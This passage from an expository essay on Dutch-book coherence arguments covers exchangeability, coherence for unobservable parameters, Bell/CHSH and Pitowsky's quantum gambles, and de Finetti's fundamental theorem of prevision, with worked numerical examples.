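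An ordinary probability distribution over what people will discover reproduces every price in the weather example, under either Weatherson's or Jaffray's terms for disjunctions, so the prices do not require a change of logic. Such prices also do not determine what the agent believes about the claim itself. In the bird example, an agent with a credence of 0.75 and a 0.6 chance of a verdict whether or not the claim is true would have the same forfeit and refund prices as the agent with a credence of 0.5. These prices determine only the probability that someone will confirm the claim, 0.45, and the probability that someone will refute it, 0.15, which are compatible with any credence from 0.45 to 0.85.

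## What does coherence require of beliefs about quantities nobody can observe?

Nobody can observe a coin's bias, whereas an expedition may one day find the bird in the forest. The bias is the coin's tendency to land heads, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and any bias strictly between 0 and 1 could produce a mixed run of heads and tails. The parameters of a statistical model raise the same difficulty, as does a universal law such as "every toss of this coin lands heads", which a single tail refutes but no run of heads can prove.

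After a seminar in 1966, the economist Jacob Marschak asked a group of statisticians and decision theorists what a probability for a claim about something unobservable could mean, if probabilities are dispositions to bet. People can bet on the next ball from a sealed urn, but nobody can settle a bet on the urn's contents without opening it. Marschak (1974), in *Personal Probabilities of Probabilities*, described most laws and theories as "urns sealed forever". Most of those who replied agreed that a probability for a theory is a figure of speech, useful as a step towards probabilities for events that people can still observe. A few saw no problem, because they accepted any number a person names as a subjective probability.

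### Exchangeability and the representation theorem

De Finetti had already worked out the majority's answer mathematically. Coin tosses are exchangeable for an agent if the agent's price for a bet on any sequence depends only on how many heads and tails it contains, so that heads-heads-tails has the same price as heads-tails-heads. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that exchangeability describes the agent's information and not the physical process. Suppose someone draws balls with replacement from an urn of unknown composition. The composition is fixed and was not chosen at random, but an agent who thinks the order of the draws is uninformative will price bets on them as if it had been.

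Exchangeable tosses need not be independent. An agent who is unsure of the coin's bias will usually pay more for a bet on heads on the second toss after seeing heads on the first.

De Finetti's representation theorem concerns an endless sequence of tosses that an agent treats as exchangeable. There is then exactly one probability distribution π over the numbers θ from 0 to 1 such that the price of any particular sequence of n tosses with k heads is

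∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dπ(θ).

The integrand is the probability that a coin of bias θ produces the sequence, and the integral averages it over the possible biases.

To see why, suppose that M of the first N tosses land heads. Exchangeability makes every order of these results equally probable, so the first n tosses are like n draws without replacement from a bag of M heads and N − M tails. If N is much larger than n, putting each draw back would barely change the probabilities, so the tosses behave almost like independent tosses of a coin with bias M/N. The agent's price is therefore close to an average of θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over the possible values θ of M/N, weighted by the agent's probabilities for those values. The approximation becomes exact in the limit as N grows. The distribution π is the limit of the agent's prices for bets on the proportion of heads in longer and longer runs.

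The argument needs a sequence that could go on for ever. Two draws without replacement from a bag with one white and one black ball are exchangeable, since white-black and black-white both have a price of 0.50. But no average over biases reproduces these prices, because under every bias there is some probability of drawing two balls of the same colour, which is impossible with this bag.

For de Finetti, the sequence has a probability and θ is a mathematical device for calculating it. *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction* notes that a distribution over θ is easier to write down than a separate price for every sequence, and that each determines the other.

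Coherence doesn't require anyone to treat tosses as exchangeable. Suppose a forecaster's price for heads is 0.50 on the first toss, and on the second 0.70 after heads and 0.40 after tails. A bet on heads then tails costs 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15, and a bet on tails then heads costs 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. The forecaster thinks the order matters, but no set of bets at these prices guarantees them a loss.

### What the bets leave open

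Belief A about a coin puts its bias at 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. Belief B puts it at 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities 0.18, 0.64 and 0.18. These beliefs look very different, since A rules out a fair coin and B makes one more likely than not.

| Particular sequence | Price under A | Price under B |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Two heads and a tail, in a given order | 0.08 | 0.08 |
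| Four heads | 0.2056 | 0.22 |
| Three heads and a tail, in a given order | 0.0544 | 0.04 |
| Two heads and two tails, in a given order | 0.0256 | 0.04 |

The price of any bet on up to three tosses depends only on the average values of θ, θ² and θ³, which are 0.5, 0.34 and 0.26 under both beliefs. The price of a bet on four tosses can also depend on the average of θ⁴, which differs between the two beliefs. If the coin melts after its third toss, no bet on the tosses can distinguish an agent with belief A from an agent with belief B. Any mixture of the two beliefs gives the same prices, so these prices are compatible with any credence from 0 to 0.64 that the coin is exactly fair. They rule out a higher credence because the variance of θ is 0.09, and a distribution with weight m at 0.5 has a variance of at most (1 − m)/4.

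Coherence therefore constrains an agent's beliefs about the bias only through the prices they imply for bets on tosses. Prices for bets on longer runs constrain those beliefs more tightly. For example, a bet that between 45% and 55% of the next thousand tosses will land heads is worth almost nothing under A and about 0.64 under B. If prices are given for runs of every length, the representation theorem implies that only one distribution over the bias fits them all.

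Even then, the prices may not determine the credence in a universal law. Under B, the price of n heads in a row is 0.18 + 0.64/2ⁿ, which falls towards 0.18 as n grows. A bet that every toss lands heads can't be worth more than this limit. It must equal the limit if probabilities are countably additive, meaning that they add up over infinite lists of incompatible events as well as finite ones. De Finetti refused to make countable additivity a condition of coherence, and violating it doesn't expose an agent to a Dutch book made of finitely many bets. With finite additivity alone, any price from 0 to 0.18 is coherent. *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability* draws a similar distinction for the bias itself: the prices determine a unique countably additive distribution, but they determine a merely finitely additive one only for a limited class of quantities.

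Some priors rule out universal laws from the start. A prior is a distribution over the parameter before any data arrive, and Laplace's prior for a coin is uniform over all biases. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) points out that a continuous prior like this gives every universal generalisation a probability of 0. After 99 heads in a row, Laplace's prior implies a price of 100/101 for a bet on another head and 0.50 for a bet on a hundred more heads in a row, but still 0 for a bet on the law that all tosses land heads. An agent who began with belief B would give that law a probability above 0.99 after ten heads. Both agents are coherent, although most scientists would also want to know which one is reasonable.

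### A referee who announces the parameter

Statisticians nevertheless routinely quote probabilities for parameters. In 1969, David Freedman and Roger Purves found a way to test such probabilities by imagining a referee who knows the parameter. Their proof covered finite sets of parameters and observations. Heath and Sudderth extended it to infinite sets in a 1976 report, *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, which became a journal article in 1978.

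The game has a bookie, a gambler and a master of ceremonies. The master of ceremonies chooses a parameter θ and draws an observation x from the statistical model's distribution for that θ. Everyone sees x. The bookie posts odds on θ, the gambler bets, and the master of ceremonies announces θ to settle the bets. The bookie is incoherent if the gambler has a betting system whose average winnings exceed some fixed positive amount for every θ.

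Suppose a coin's bias toward heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the observation is a single toss. A bookie who ignores the toss quotes 0.50 for each bias. The gambler bets on 0.8 after heads and on 0.2 after tails.

| Gambler's result | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias is 0.8 | +0.50, with probability 0.8 | −0.50, with probability 0.2 | +0.30 |
| Bias is 0.2 | −0.50, with probability 0.2 | +0.50, with probability 0.8 | +0.30 |

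The gambler can lose on a particular toss but gains 0.30 on average, whichever bias the master of ceremonies chose. The bookie could have prevented this by using Bayes' rule with any prior. Heads is four times as probable under a bias of 0.8 as under 0.2, and tails is four times as probable under 0.2 as under 0.8, so the bookie is safe if and only if the odds quoted on 0.8 after heads are sixteen times the odds quoted after tails.

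Heath and Sudderth's theorem generalises this. If the bookie's odds form a probability distribution for each observation, they are coherent exactly when they are the posterior of some prior, meaning the distribution that results from updating the prior on the observation. The prior may be only finitely additive. *Coherent and Continuous Inference* (Lane and Sudderth, 1983) shows that it must be an ordinary, countably additive prior if the model and the odds vary continuously and either the parameters or the observations form a compact set, as the biases from 0 to 1 do.

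This is a strong result, but it is weaker than de Finetti's because the gambler wins only on average and may lose in some states. It also assumes more, because the average comes from the statistical model, which the bookie has to accept. Eaton and Freedman, in *Dutch book against some ‘objective’ priors*, report that some readers see the step to conditional bets as a small variation on de Finetti, while others find it "subversive".

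### Bets on future observations

The referee is unnecessary in the coin example. The same bookie thinks each bias equally likely after either result of the first toss, and so quotes 0.50 for heads on the second. Under both biases, the two tosses match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A gambler who always bets that the second toss will match the first gains 0.18 on average, from bets that somebody can settle. If the bookie also quotes 0.68 for a match before the first toss, as anyone who accepts the model should, the gain becomes certain. The gambler sells the bet on a match for 0.68 and buys it back for 0.50 after the first toss, whatever the result.

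In 1984, Lane and Sudderth moved the general theory from parameters to predictions. *Coherent Predictions are Strategic* (Lane and Sudderth, 1985) considers two quantities observed one after the other, with no parameter. The bookie quotes prices for the pair, and for the second given the first. He can avoid a sure loss exactly when his prices for the pair form a finitely additive probability and his conditional prices average out to them, as the law of total probability requires. A bookie who quotes 0.25 for each of the four results of two tosses, and 0.50 for heads on the second toss whatever happened on the first, meets this condition. He could be exploited in the referee's game only because everyone there agreed that the bias was 0.2 or 0.8; without that model, his prices are those of someone who thinks the coin is fair.

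Statisticians usually accept a model, so bets on predictions can still expose them to a sure loss. In 2004 Eaton and Freedman made a Dutch book against a prior that Harold Jeffreys had recommended, and that many Bayesians adopted, for measurements with several components. The model is a normal distribution with mean zero and an unknown covariance matrix, which describes how widely each component varies and how closely the components move together. Jeffreys's prior is improper, meaning that its total weight is infinite and so it is not a probability distribution, but applying Bayes' rule to it still gives a proper probability distribution for the next measurement.

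With two components and three past measurements, there is a probability of about 0.182, under every covariance matrix, that the square of the next measurement's first component exceeds the sum of the squares of the three earlier first components. The formulas in Eaton and Freedman's paper imply that a statistician with Jeffreys's prior gives this event a probability of 0.293, whatever the three measurements were. A gambler who charges the statistician 0.293 for a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs gains about 0.11 on average. If the statistician is also willing, before seeing any data, to sell the bet for 0.182, its probability under the model, the gambler can buy it then and resell it after the three measurements for a certain profit.

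With only one component, the two probabilities agree and there is no Dutch book. Eaton (2008), in *Dutch book in simple multivariate normal prediction*, shows that the problem is more widespread with two or more components. He studies predictions that respect a symmetry of the problem, including the naive method of treating the sample covariance as the true one. Only one of these predictions is safe from a Dutch book, and it has the drawback of depending on which component the statistician lists first.

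An improper prior, whose total weight is infinite, can still give a coherent posterior. Heath and Sudderth show that if a measurement is normally distributed with an unknown mean and known variance, the usual posterior, centred on the measurement, is coherent. This posterior is formally derived from a flat improper prior, but a proper, finitely additive prior gives the same one.

### Starting from predictions

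Some statisticians conclude that they should start from predictions and then derive any beliefs they want about parameters. Dennis Lindley, quoted in *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023), advised concentrating "not on Greek letters but on the Roman letters", meaning on observations rather than parameters. Fortini and Petrone describe how to do so. A rule that gives a probability for the next observation after every possible history determines a probability for every sequence of observations. If these probabilities are exchangeable, the representation theorem supplies a prior, so the statistician does not have to choose one.

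Edwin Fong, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker (2023), in *Martingale Posterior Distributions*, turned this idea into a method of inference. They treat uncertainty about a parameter as uncertainty about the missing observations. Suppose seven of ten tosses landed heads, and the forecaster's probability that the next toss lands heads is always (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). A computer draws the eleventh toss with probability 8/12 of heads, updates the probability, draws the twelfth, and continues for thousands of tosses. The final proportion of heads is one possible value of the coin's bias. Repeating the simulation gives a distribution of values, which in this case is the posterior from Laplace's uniform prior.

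Many useful prediction rules are not exchangeable, and the conditions for exchangeability are hard to check. *Bayesian Predictive Inference* discusses a weaker condition: given the observations so far, all future observations must have the same distribution. Today's price for a bet on heads must then be the same for the next toss and the hundredth. A forecaster can therefore let the order of past results affect the forecasts, as long as the forecasts have no predictable drift.

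Recent work applies both kinds of bet to machine learning. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) tests whether a model's present forecast equals the average of the forecasts it would make after an update. Suppose a model gives rain on Sunday a probability of 0.60, considers a hot and a cool Saturday equally likely, and would forecast 0.70 after a hot one and 0.40 after a cool one. The average is 0.55. A bookmaker sells the model a bet on rain for 0.60 and pays it 0.55 for a promise to pay him the bet's price on Saturday. On Saturday the model pays him that price, and he uses the money to buy the bet back. He makes 0.05 whatever the weather, and every contract depends only on something people can observe. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which examines probabilities from language-model agents, defines a Dutch book by bets on hypotheses themselves, and so assumes that a referee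 can settle those bets.

Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, thinks that unobservable parameters call for a different standard. If a forecast gives an event a probability of practically zero and the event happens, the forecast was wrong. No observation can refute a probability for a parameter this directly, so Martin asks how often a method would give high probabilities to false claims. He relies on a 2019 theorem by Balch and colleagues, which shows that every method that produces a posterior density will very often give high probabilities to some false claims. For instance, if a normal measurement has variance 1 and the posterior is centred on the measurement, the claim that the mean is more than 0.01 from zero always has a posterior probability above 0.99, even if the mean is exactly zero.

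This posterior is nevertheless coherent in Heath and Sudderth's sense. A Dutch book has to win for every value of the mean, and a gambler who always bets that the mean is within 0.01 of zero does very well if it is zero but loses on average if it is far from zero. Martin replies that some ordinary-looking claims suffer from the same fault, and he prefers to give up probabilities for parameters. He wants protection in each case separately, whereas coherence rules out only a gambler who wins whatever the truth is.

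### Acting on what nobody will see

A realist about hidden quantities will find de Finetti's view too strict. Laplace gave odds of 11,000 to 1 that his estimate of Saturn's mass was right to within one per cent, although nobody was likely to settle the matter in his lifetime. *Probably a discovery* (2011) treats such bets as hypothetical, a way of getting people to say what they really believe. On that reading, the imaginary referee causes no problem, because Saturn has a mass that he could announce. It is less clear what he would announce about a parameter that exists only in a model.

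The realist can also point out that such beliefs guide action. Suppose that a bacterium and a virus cause the same fever, that it runs the same course without treatment, and that an antibiotic helps only against the bacterium. No laboratory will test the patient. The doctor's prices for bets on the untreated fever don't depend on her credence in the bacterium, but that credence determines whether she prescribes the drug. De Finetti could reply that the credence matters only because it implies a probability of recovery with the drug, and recovery is observable. This is correct for any treatment covered by the available bets. But the doctor's belief about the cause also affects what she expects from drugs that nobody has yet invented, and no list of bets drawn up today covers those.

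People sometimes care about the hidden fact itself. A donor may send medicine to a village and want it to work, even if no news will ever come back. Wald's complete class theorem applies to such choices because the losses it assumes depend on the true state, whether or not anyone ever discovers it.

A statistician sees one toss of the coin whose bias is 0.2 or 0.8 and guesses the bias, losing 1 if the guess is wrong. Guessing 0.8 after heads and 0.2 after tails gives an expected loss of 0.2 under either bias. Doing the reverse gives 0.8 under either, so it is worse whichever bias is true, even if nobody ever finds out. Each rule corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its expected losses in each state, and randomising between rules fills in the points between them. If no available rule does at least as well as a given rule in every state and better in one, a hyperplane separates the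 given rule's point from all the points that would improve on it. The direction of that hyperplane gives the weights of a prior, much as the separating hyperplane in the Dutch-book proof gives the stakes.

The assumed losses play much the same role as settled bets in de Finetti's theorem. If a statistician's loss is the same whether the guess is right or wrong, the theorem places no restriction on what to guess. The choices also don't reveal a unique prior. The sensible rule for the coin minimises expected loss for any prior that gives the bias of 0.8 a weight between 0.2 and 0.8. Weights of one half each with equal losses also lead to the same choices as weights of one third on 0.2 and two thirds on 0.8 with errors twice as bad when the bias is 0.2. The theorem constrains beliefs and losses together, so inferring the beliefs from the choices requires already knowing how the losses in different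 hidden states compare.

With infinitely many states, a rule can also minimise expected loss under some finitely additive prior and still do worse than another rule in every state. Heath and Sudderth prove that, for bounded losses, the rules that minimise expected loss under such a prior are those that no other rule beats by a fixed margin in every state. Estimating the mean of a normal distribution by the measurement itself minimises expected squared error under a finitely additive prior. But Charles Stein showed in 1956 that, in three or more dimensions, another estimator has a smaller expected error for every possible mean. Its advantage shrinks towards zero as the mean moves away from the origin, so there is no fixed margin.

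## What if two variables can each be observed, but not both together?

Three closed boxes, A, B and C, stand on a table. Each holds a gem or is empty. A player may open any two of them, and the third then locks permanently. Two boxes differ if exactly one of them holds a gem. An agent has a price of 0.80 for each of three bets: that A and B differ, that A and C differ, and that B and C differ.

If someone could open all three boxes, these prices would allow a Dutch book. At least two of the boxes must match, so at most two pairs differ. The agent would pay 2.40 for the three bets and collect at most 2. But the rules let people see only one pair, and the seller refunds the price of a bet on any other pair.

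| Agent's net result after buying all three bets | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| All three boxes open | −0.40 | −2.40 |
| One pair opens, the other two bets are called off | +0.20 | −0.80 |

No other choice of stakes would help the bookmaker. Suppose the agent also has a price of 0.50 for a gem in each box. For any pair, its prices are then 0.40 for each of the two ways the boxes can differ and 0.10 for each of the two ways they can match, which form an ordinary probability distribution. Let a state specify only what people will see, namely which pair opens and what it contains. If each pair has a one-third chance of opening, multiplying these chances by the agent's prices gives a distribution over twelve states. It reproduces every refund price, so by the converse theorem there is no Dutch book. Yet no distribution over the eight possible contents of the three boxes gives the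 same prices. Coherence within each observable pair therefore does not guarantee a single probability distribution over all the variables.

The boxes come from a parable by the logician Ernst Specker, in which a suitor who opens any two boxes always finds one full and one empty. *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (2010) notes that a hidden mechanism that moves gems in and out of closed boxes could produce this result. Without such a mechanism, the parable needs three measurements of which any two, but not all three, can be made together. The standard measurements of quantum theory never have this property, because if every two of them are compatible, so are all three. Quantum theory does produce a similar conflict with four quantities.

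### Two photons and four bets

John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt proposed the experiment in 1969, and physicists call it CHSH after their initials. A source emits pairs of photons, sending one of each pair to Alice's laboratory and the other to Bob's, far away. Each photon meets a polarising filter and either passes or does not. Alice and Bob each set their filter to one of two angles. A₁ and A₂ are the results at Alice's first and second angles, and B₁ and B₂ are the results at Bob's. Measuring a photon at one angle destroys or alters it, so Alice can learn A₁ or A₂ but not both, and Bob can learn only B₁ or B₂.

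There are four bets: that A₁ matches B₁, that A₁ matches B₂, that A₂ matches B₁, and that A₂ differs from B₂. If all four quantities have definite values, at most three of these bets can win. If the first three win, A₂ equals B₁, which equals A₁, which equals B₂, so the fourth loses.

For suitably prepared photons, the quantum probability that the two results match is the squared cosine of the angle between the filters. Let Alice's angles be 0° and 45° and Bob's 22.5° and −22.5°. The filters in each of the first three bets are 22.5° apart, so the results match with probability cos² 22.5°, or about 0.854. In the fourth bet they are 67.5° apart, so the results match with probability 0.146 and differ with probability 0.854. An agent who follows quantum theory therefore prices the four bets at 3.414 in total, although they would return at most 3 under any joint assignment of values. *On Noncontextual,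 Non-Kolmogorovian Hidden Variable Theories* (Feintzeig and Fletcher 2016) cites experiments from 1982 to 2015 whose results violate limits of this kind, as quantum theory predicts.

A bookmaker still can't collect the difference of 0.414. He can sell the agent all four bets for 3.414, but each pair of photons settles only one of them, and he has to refund the other three. He keeps the 0.854 price of the settled bet, which pays the agent 1 with probability 0.854, so he breaks even on average. Measuring a new pair at the other angles would settle bets about that pair and leave the old bets undecided.

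This conclusion depends on the refund. If buyers forfeited the price of undecided bets, as in the electron example, and each combination of angles were equally likely, each bet would be worth only about 0.213. If buyers kept undecided bets and valued them in each possible state, the four bets together would be worth at most 3. But that valuation assumes that all four quantities have values in each state, which is disputed.

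### When does a joint distribution exist?

The quantum prices imply contradictory probabilities for whether B₁ and B₂ match, which Bob can never check because he can't observe both together. A₁ differs from B₁ and from B₂ with probability 0.146 each. B₁ and B₂ can differ only if A₁ differs from one of them, so in any joint distribution they differ with probability at most 0.293. A₂ usually matches B₁ and differs from B₂, so by the same reasoning B₁ and B₂ match with probability at most 0.293. But B₁ and B₂ must either match or differ, so the two probabilities should add up to 1, and their sum is at most 0.586.

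Without such a conflict, one can build a joint distribution from its parts. *Why quantum correlations are shocking* (2024) describes the general condition: each of Alice's quantities must have a joint distribution with all of Bob's, and these distributions must all give the same joint distribution for Bob's quantities. One can then draw values for Bob's quantities, then draw each of Alice's separately from its distribution given those values.

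Arthur Fine turned this condition into a test in 1982. His theorem assumes that the probability of each single result is the same whichever measurement accompanies it. Physicists call this no-signalling, because if it failed, Alice could send Bob a message by her choice of angle. Given no-signalling, a joint distribution exists exactly when four bets like those above have a total price between 1 and 3, whichever of the four pairs has the bet on "differ". These four possible packages have two limits each, which makes eight inequalities. A joint distribution must satisfy them, since any assignment of values wins either one or three of the four bets. *Two Proofs of Fine's Theorem* (Halliwell, 2014) describes the other half, that the eight inequalities are also sufficient, as the striking result. Suppose an agent's prices are coherent for each pair and satisfy no-signalling, but fit no joint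 distribution. A bookmaker who could inspect all four quantities would need only to buy or sell one of the four packages to exploit that agent.

Fine also has a version for three two-valued quantities, which *Resolving game theoretical dilemmas with quantum states* (2023) sets out as four inequalities. For the boxes, these require that the prices of the three "differ" bets add up to at most 2 and that no price exceed the sum of the other two. Prices of 0.80 each break the first requirement, and prices of 0.90, 0.20 and 0.20 break the second. *Contextuality, Complementarity, Signaling, and Bell tests* (2022) points out that George Boole studied conditions of this type in 1862. That was long before anyone had a physical reason to expect exceptions.

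Measurements that cannot be made together may still have a joint distribution. For example, if the four CHSH bets each had a price of 0.70, and each photon were equally likely to pass or not at every angle, all eight inequalities would hold. *A Note on Bell's Theorem Logical Consistency* (2020) stresses this point and distinguishes Fine's test from his second result, which is that a joint distribution exists exactly when a local hidden-variable theory can reproduce the probabilities. In such a theory, something the photons carry from the source fixes the chances of each result, and the setting of the distant filter has no influence. John Bell proved in 1964 that no such theory can reproduce all the predictions of quantum theory.

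### Pitowsky's quantum gambles

In *Betting on the Outcomes of Measurements* (2003), the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky treats quantum probability as coherent betting with refunds. His "quantum gamble" has four stages. First, someone prepares a physical system by a method everyone knows. The bookmaker then announces a finite list of measurements, no two of which can be made together, and the agent bets on the outcomes of each. Next, the bookmaker chooses one measurement and returns the money staked on the others. Finally, someone makes the chosen measurement and the bets on it are settled.

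The agent's prices must satisfy two rules. Rule 1 is that the prices for the outcomes of any one measurement form a probability distribution. An agent who breaks it is open to the usual Dutch book, since the bookmaker may choose any measurement on the list. Rule 2 is that an outcome shared by two measurements has the same price in both. In the CHSH experiment, for example, the price of "Alice's photon passes at 0°" must not depend on Bob's angle.

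No Dutch book enforces Rule 2. A bookmaker who buys a bet on the shared outcome at 0.50 in one measurement and sells it at 0.60 in the other will have to call off one of the trades. Pitowsky concedes that his argument for this rule is weaker. He thinks an agent who breaks it has misunderstood the game, and compares them to someone who believes that coins have a third side, the "belly", which never shows when anyone tosses the coin. That person's bets on heads and tails are safe from a Dutch book, but the theory behind them is odd. The comparison works only if the two measurements share an outcome, which is a fact about physics that coherence cannot establish.

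Together the rules have surprising consequences. One of Pitowsky's gambles has seven measurements with three outcomes each. With a dot for any outcome that belongs to only one measurement, they are

(a, b, ·), (a, c, ·), (b, d, f), (c, e, g), (f, g, ·), (d, h, ·) and (e, h, ·).

Suppose the agent is certain of a. By Rule 1, the prices of b and c are 0, so d and f together cost 1, and so do e and g. But f and g together cost at most 1, so d and e together cost at least 1. Since h shares a measurement with each of d and e, its price is at most 0.50.

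If every outcome had a definite value in advance, the limit would be stricter. With *a* true, *b* and *c* would be false. Then either *d* or *f* would be true, and either *e* or *g* would be true. Since *f* and *g* could not both be true, at least one of *d* and *e* would be true, so *h* would be false. The price of *h* would therefore have to be 0 under any joint distribution. Pitowsky shows how to carry out the gamble with measurements on a single particle, for which quantum theory gives *h* a probability of 0.10. An agent who follows quantum theory obeys both rules, but no joint distribution fits the agent's prices.

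Pitowsky also considers a gamble that includes every complete measurement on a system with at least three distinguishable outcomes. Andrew Gleason's 1957 theorem implies that the only prices that satisfy both rules are then those given by the Born rule, the standard recipe for calculating quantum probabilities. But the list of measurements, and the outcomes they share, come from quantum theory. In the CHSH gamble alone, an agent could satisfy both rules with a price of 1 for each of the four bets. No quantum system behaves that way, so coherence does not explain why the total for quantum systems never exceeds 3.414.

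Advocates of QBism, who regard quantum probabilities as personal degrees of belief, take a similar view of what Dutch-book arguments can show. *Born's rule as a quantum extension of Bayesian coherence* (2020) points out that coherence alone cannot connect an agent's probabilities in two different experiments, because bets on a measurement that nobody performs never take effect. The paper therefore treats the Born rule as an addition to coherence.

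### Sure losses and inaccurate estimates

Some philosophers judge credences and estimates by accuracy rather than by bets. On this view, an estimate is defective if some alternative is certain to be closer to the truth. In the geometrical proof of the Dutch-book theorem, this defect occurs together with vulnerability to a Dutch book, because the point c that fixes the bookmaker's stakes is also closer to every state than the agent's prices are.

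*Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (Steeger 2018) considers agents who estimate the chances of measurement results because they don't know which quantum state a device has prepared. A quantum state is the physicist's description of a system, used with the Born rule to calculate those chances. Steeger shows that for finite-dimensional systems, which include the pair of photons in CHSH, the estimates that avoid a sure loss are exactly those for which no alternative is certain to be more accurate. In infinite dimensions, some estimates are open to a sure loss even though no alternative is certain to be more accurate.

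An estimate can expose an agent to a sure loss even when no other estimate is certain to be more accurate. Suppose a chance may be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but never 0, and an agent estimates it at 0. The agent will sell for nothing a contract that pays an amount equal to the chance, and is then certain to owe something. But no other estimate is certain to be closer to the truth. If the chance is 1/1000, for example, an estimate of 0.01 is further from it than 0 is. Steeger's proof uses a quantum measurement with an outcome whose chance may be as small as you like but is never zero. He sides with de Finetti's later view that a sure loss matters only if it always exceeds some fixed amount.

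In CHSH, which prices are more accurate depends on what we measure accuracy against, not on this gap. Suppose all four bets have truth values, even though nobody can learn them all. When three bets win, the quantum prices have a total squared error of 0.79, while prices of 0.75 for every bet have an error of 0.75. When one bet wins, the errors are 2.21 and 1.75. The lower prices are certain to be more accurate, whether or not anyone can settle the bets. If we instead measure accuracy against chances, as in Steeger's approach, the quantum prices are exactly right for photons prepared in this way. De Finetti and the QBists would reject that comparison because they deny that objective chances exist.

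### Weaker coherence or mistaken beliefs?

Pitowsky holds that a rational agent in a quantum gamble needs a probability distribution over the outcomes of each measurement and must give an outcome the same price in every measurement that includes it, but does not need a joint distribution over the outcomes of all the measurements. A defender of classical probability can reply that the agent should still have a joint credence about how the world is, and that physics shows some joint credences to be wrong.

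One can accept quantum theory without giving up ordinary probability. As with the boxes, there is an ordinary distribution over the angles people choose and the results they see. In David Bohm's theory, every particle also has a definite position, and the result of every measurement follows from these positions. Someone who believes this theory has an ordinary distribution over the positions and, as Pitowsky grants, bets just like anyone else who uses quantum theory. Fine's limit doesn't apply to Bohm's theory because a result on one side can depend on the filter on the other.

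The experiments count against a more specific belief, that A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂ all have values that do not depend on the distant filter and are unrelated to the chosen angles. An agent who is certain of this must have four prices that add up to at most 3. If it sells each bet for 0.75 and the angles vary at random, it will lose about 0.10 per round on average. The agent loses because its beliefs about photons are wrong. Its prices are coherent, so the loss is not a Dutch book.

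Pitowsky objects that nobody can ever know the particle positions in Bohm's theory more precisely than the quantum probabilities allow, so he calls the theory's determinism a myth. This is a good reason for a gambler to ignore the positions, but it doesn't show that they don't exist. Coherence can't settle whether they exist, because no bet on them would ever pay out.

Feintzeig and Fletcher try to extend the Dutch book to certain theories that keep hidden values but give them non-classical probabilities, such as negative ones. For some experiments, if such a theory gives ordinary probabilities to each set of compatible measurements, it must give probability 0 to every event on a finite list, even though at least one of those events has to happen. An agent who believed the theory would sell bets on all of them for nothing and owe money on at least one. Some of these bets cannot be settled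 together, but they reply that people can settle each bet on its own, and that asking whether any of the events happens is just asking whether anything happens.

With refundable bets, this reply does not produce a sure loss. The bookmaker can test only compatible events, finds that none of those has happened, and refunds the bets on the rest. As with the refundable bets on Stewball and Molly, selling the separate bets does not commit anyone to a bet on their disjunction. The argument is still a problem for an agent who believes in the hidden values, because in every state the agent considers possible, some event happens that the agent gives a probability of 0. Steeger and Teh (2017), in *Two Forms of Inconsistency in Quantum Foundations*, show that formal Dutch books of this kind arise whenever the observed probabilities fit no joint distribution. They doubt that these books prove anyone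 irrational, because the argument requires the theory to specify in a certain way how its hidden states connect to results, and the theory need not do so.

For any list of bets with refunds, the Dutch-book theorem alone therefore supports only the weaker requirement that there be a distribution over what people can observe. Requiring a joint distribution as well takes a reason to include the unobserved values in the list of states. We have such a reason with ordinary boxes, because opening one box doesn't change what is in another. Someone who prices all three "differ" bets at 0.80 is coherent, but must suspect that the gems move or that whoever chooses the pair has already looked inside. With photons, the corresponding reason is the assumption that each photon carries a fixed answer for every angle. The experiments show that this assumption can't be true if the answers are also independent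 of the distant filter and of the choice of angles.

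## What if only some variables can be bet on, or money is worth more in some states?

In the CHSH experiment, physics prevents people from settling certain bets together. Usually, though, a bet is unavailable because nobody offers it. A bookmaker may take bets on whether Stewball wins and on whether it rains during the race, but not on whether Stewball wins in the rain. An agent may have a credence in all three but can bet on only the first two.

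### The fundamental theorem of prevision

De Finetti used the word "prevision" for the price at which an agent will buy or sell a contract with any numerical payoff. His fundamental theorem of prevision extends the result about intervals from events to all such contracts. If an agent has coherent prices for some of them, the coherent prices for one more form an interval, which may be a single point.

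Suppose there are finitely many states, and contracts X₁, …, Xₘ have prices q₁, …, qₘ. A probability distribution w over the states reproduces these prices if the average payoff of each contract under w equals its price. There may be many such distributions. Each of them gives the new contract Y an average payoff

w(1)Y(1) + w(2)Y(2) + … + w(n)Y(n),

where 1, …, n are the states. By the Dutch-book theorem, a price for Y is coherent exactly when it equals one of these averages. If two distributions reproduce the old prices, so does every mixture of the two, so the averages leave no gaps between the smallest and the largest.

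Nau's *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability* (1981) treats the search for such a distribution as a linear programming problem, which means maximising or minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Suppose an agent prices A at 0.60 and B at 0.70, and let x be the probability of both. Then "A without B" has probability 0.60 − x, "B without A" has 0.70 − x, and "neither" has x − 0.30. None of these can be negative, so x lies between 0.30 and 0.60.

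Every linear programming problem has a paired problem, called its dual, and here the dual is a search for bets. The lower limit of 0.30 is the net cost of buying the bets on A and B for 1.30 and borrowing 1, which must be repaid whatever happens. After repayment, this package pays 1 if both events happen, 0 if only one does and −1 if neither does, which is never more than a bet on "A and B" pays. If the agent priced "A and B" at 0.25, a bookmaker could therefore make a sure profit by buying that bet from the agent and selling the agent the other two.

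| Bookmaker's net result | Both happen | Only one happens | Neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on "A and B", bought at 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Bets on A and on B, sold at 0.60 and 0.70 | −0.70 | +0.30 | +1.30 |
| All three together | +0.05 | +0.05 | +1.05 |

The upper limit is 0.60, the price of A, because a bet on A pays whenever a bet on "A and B" does.

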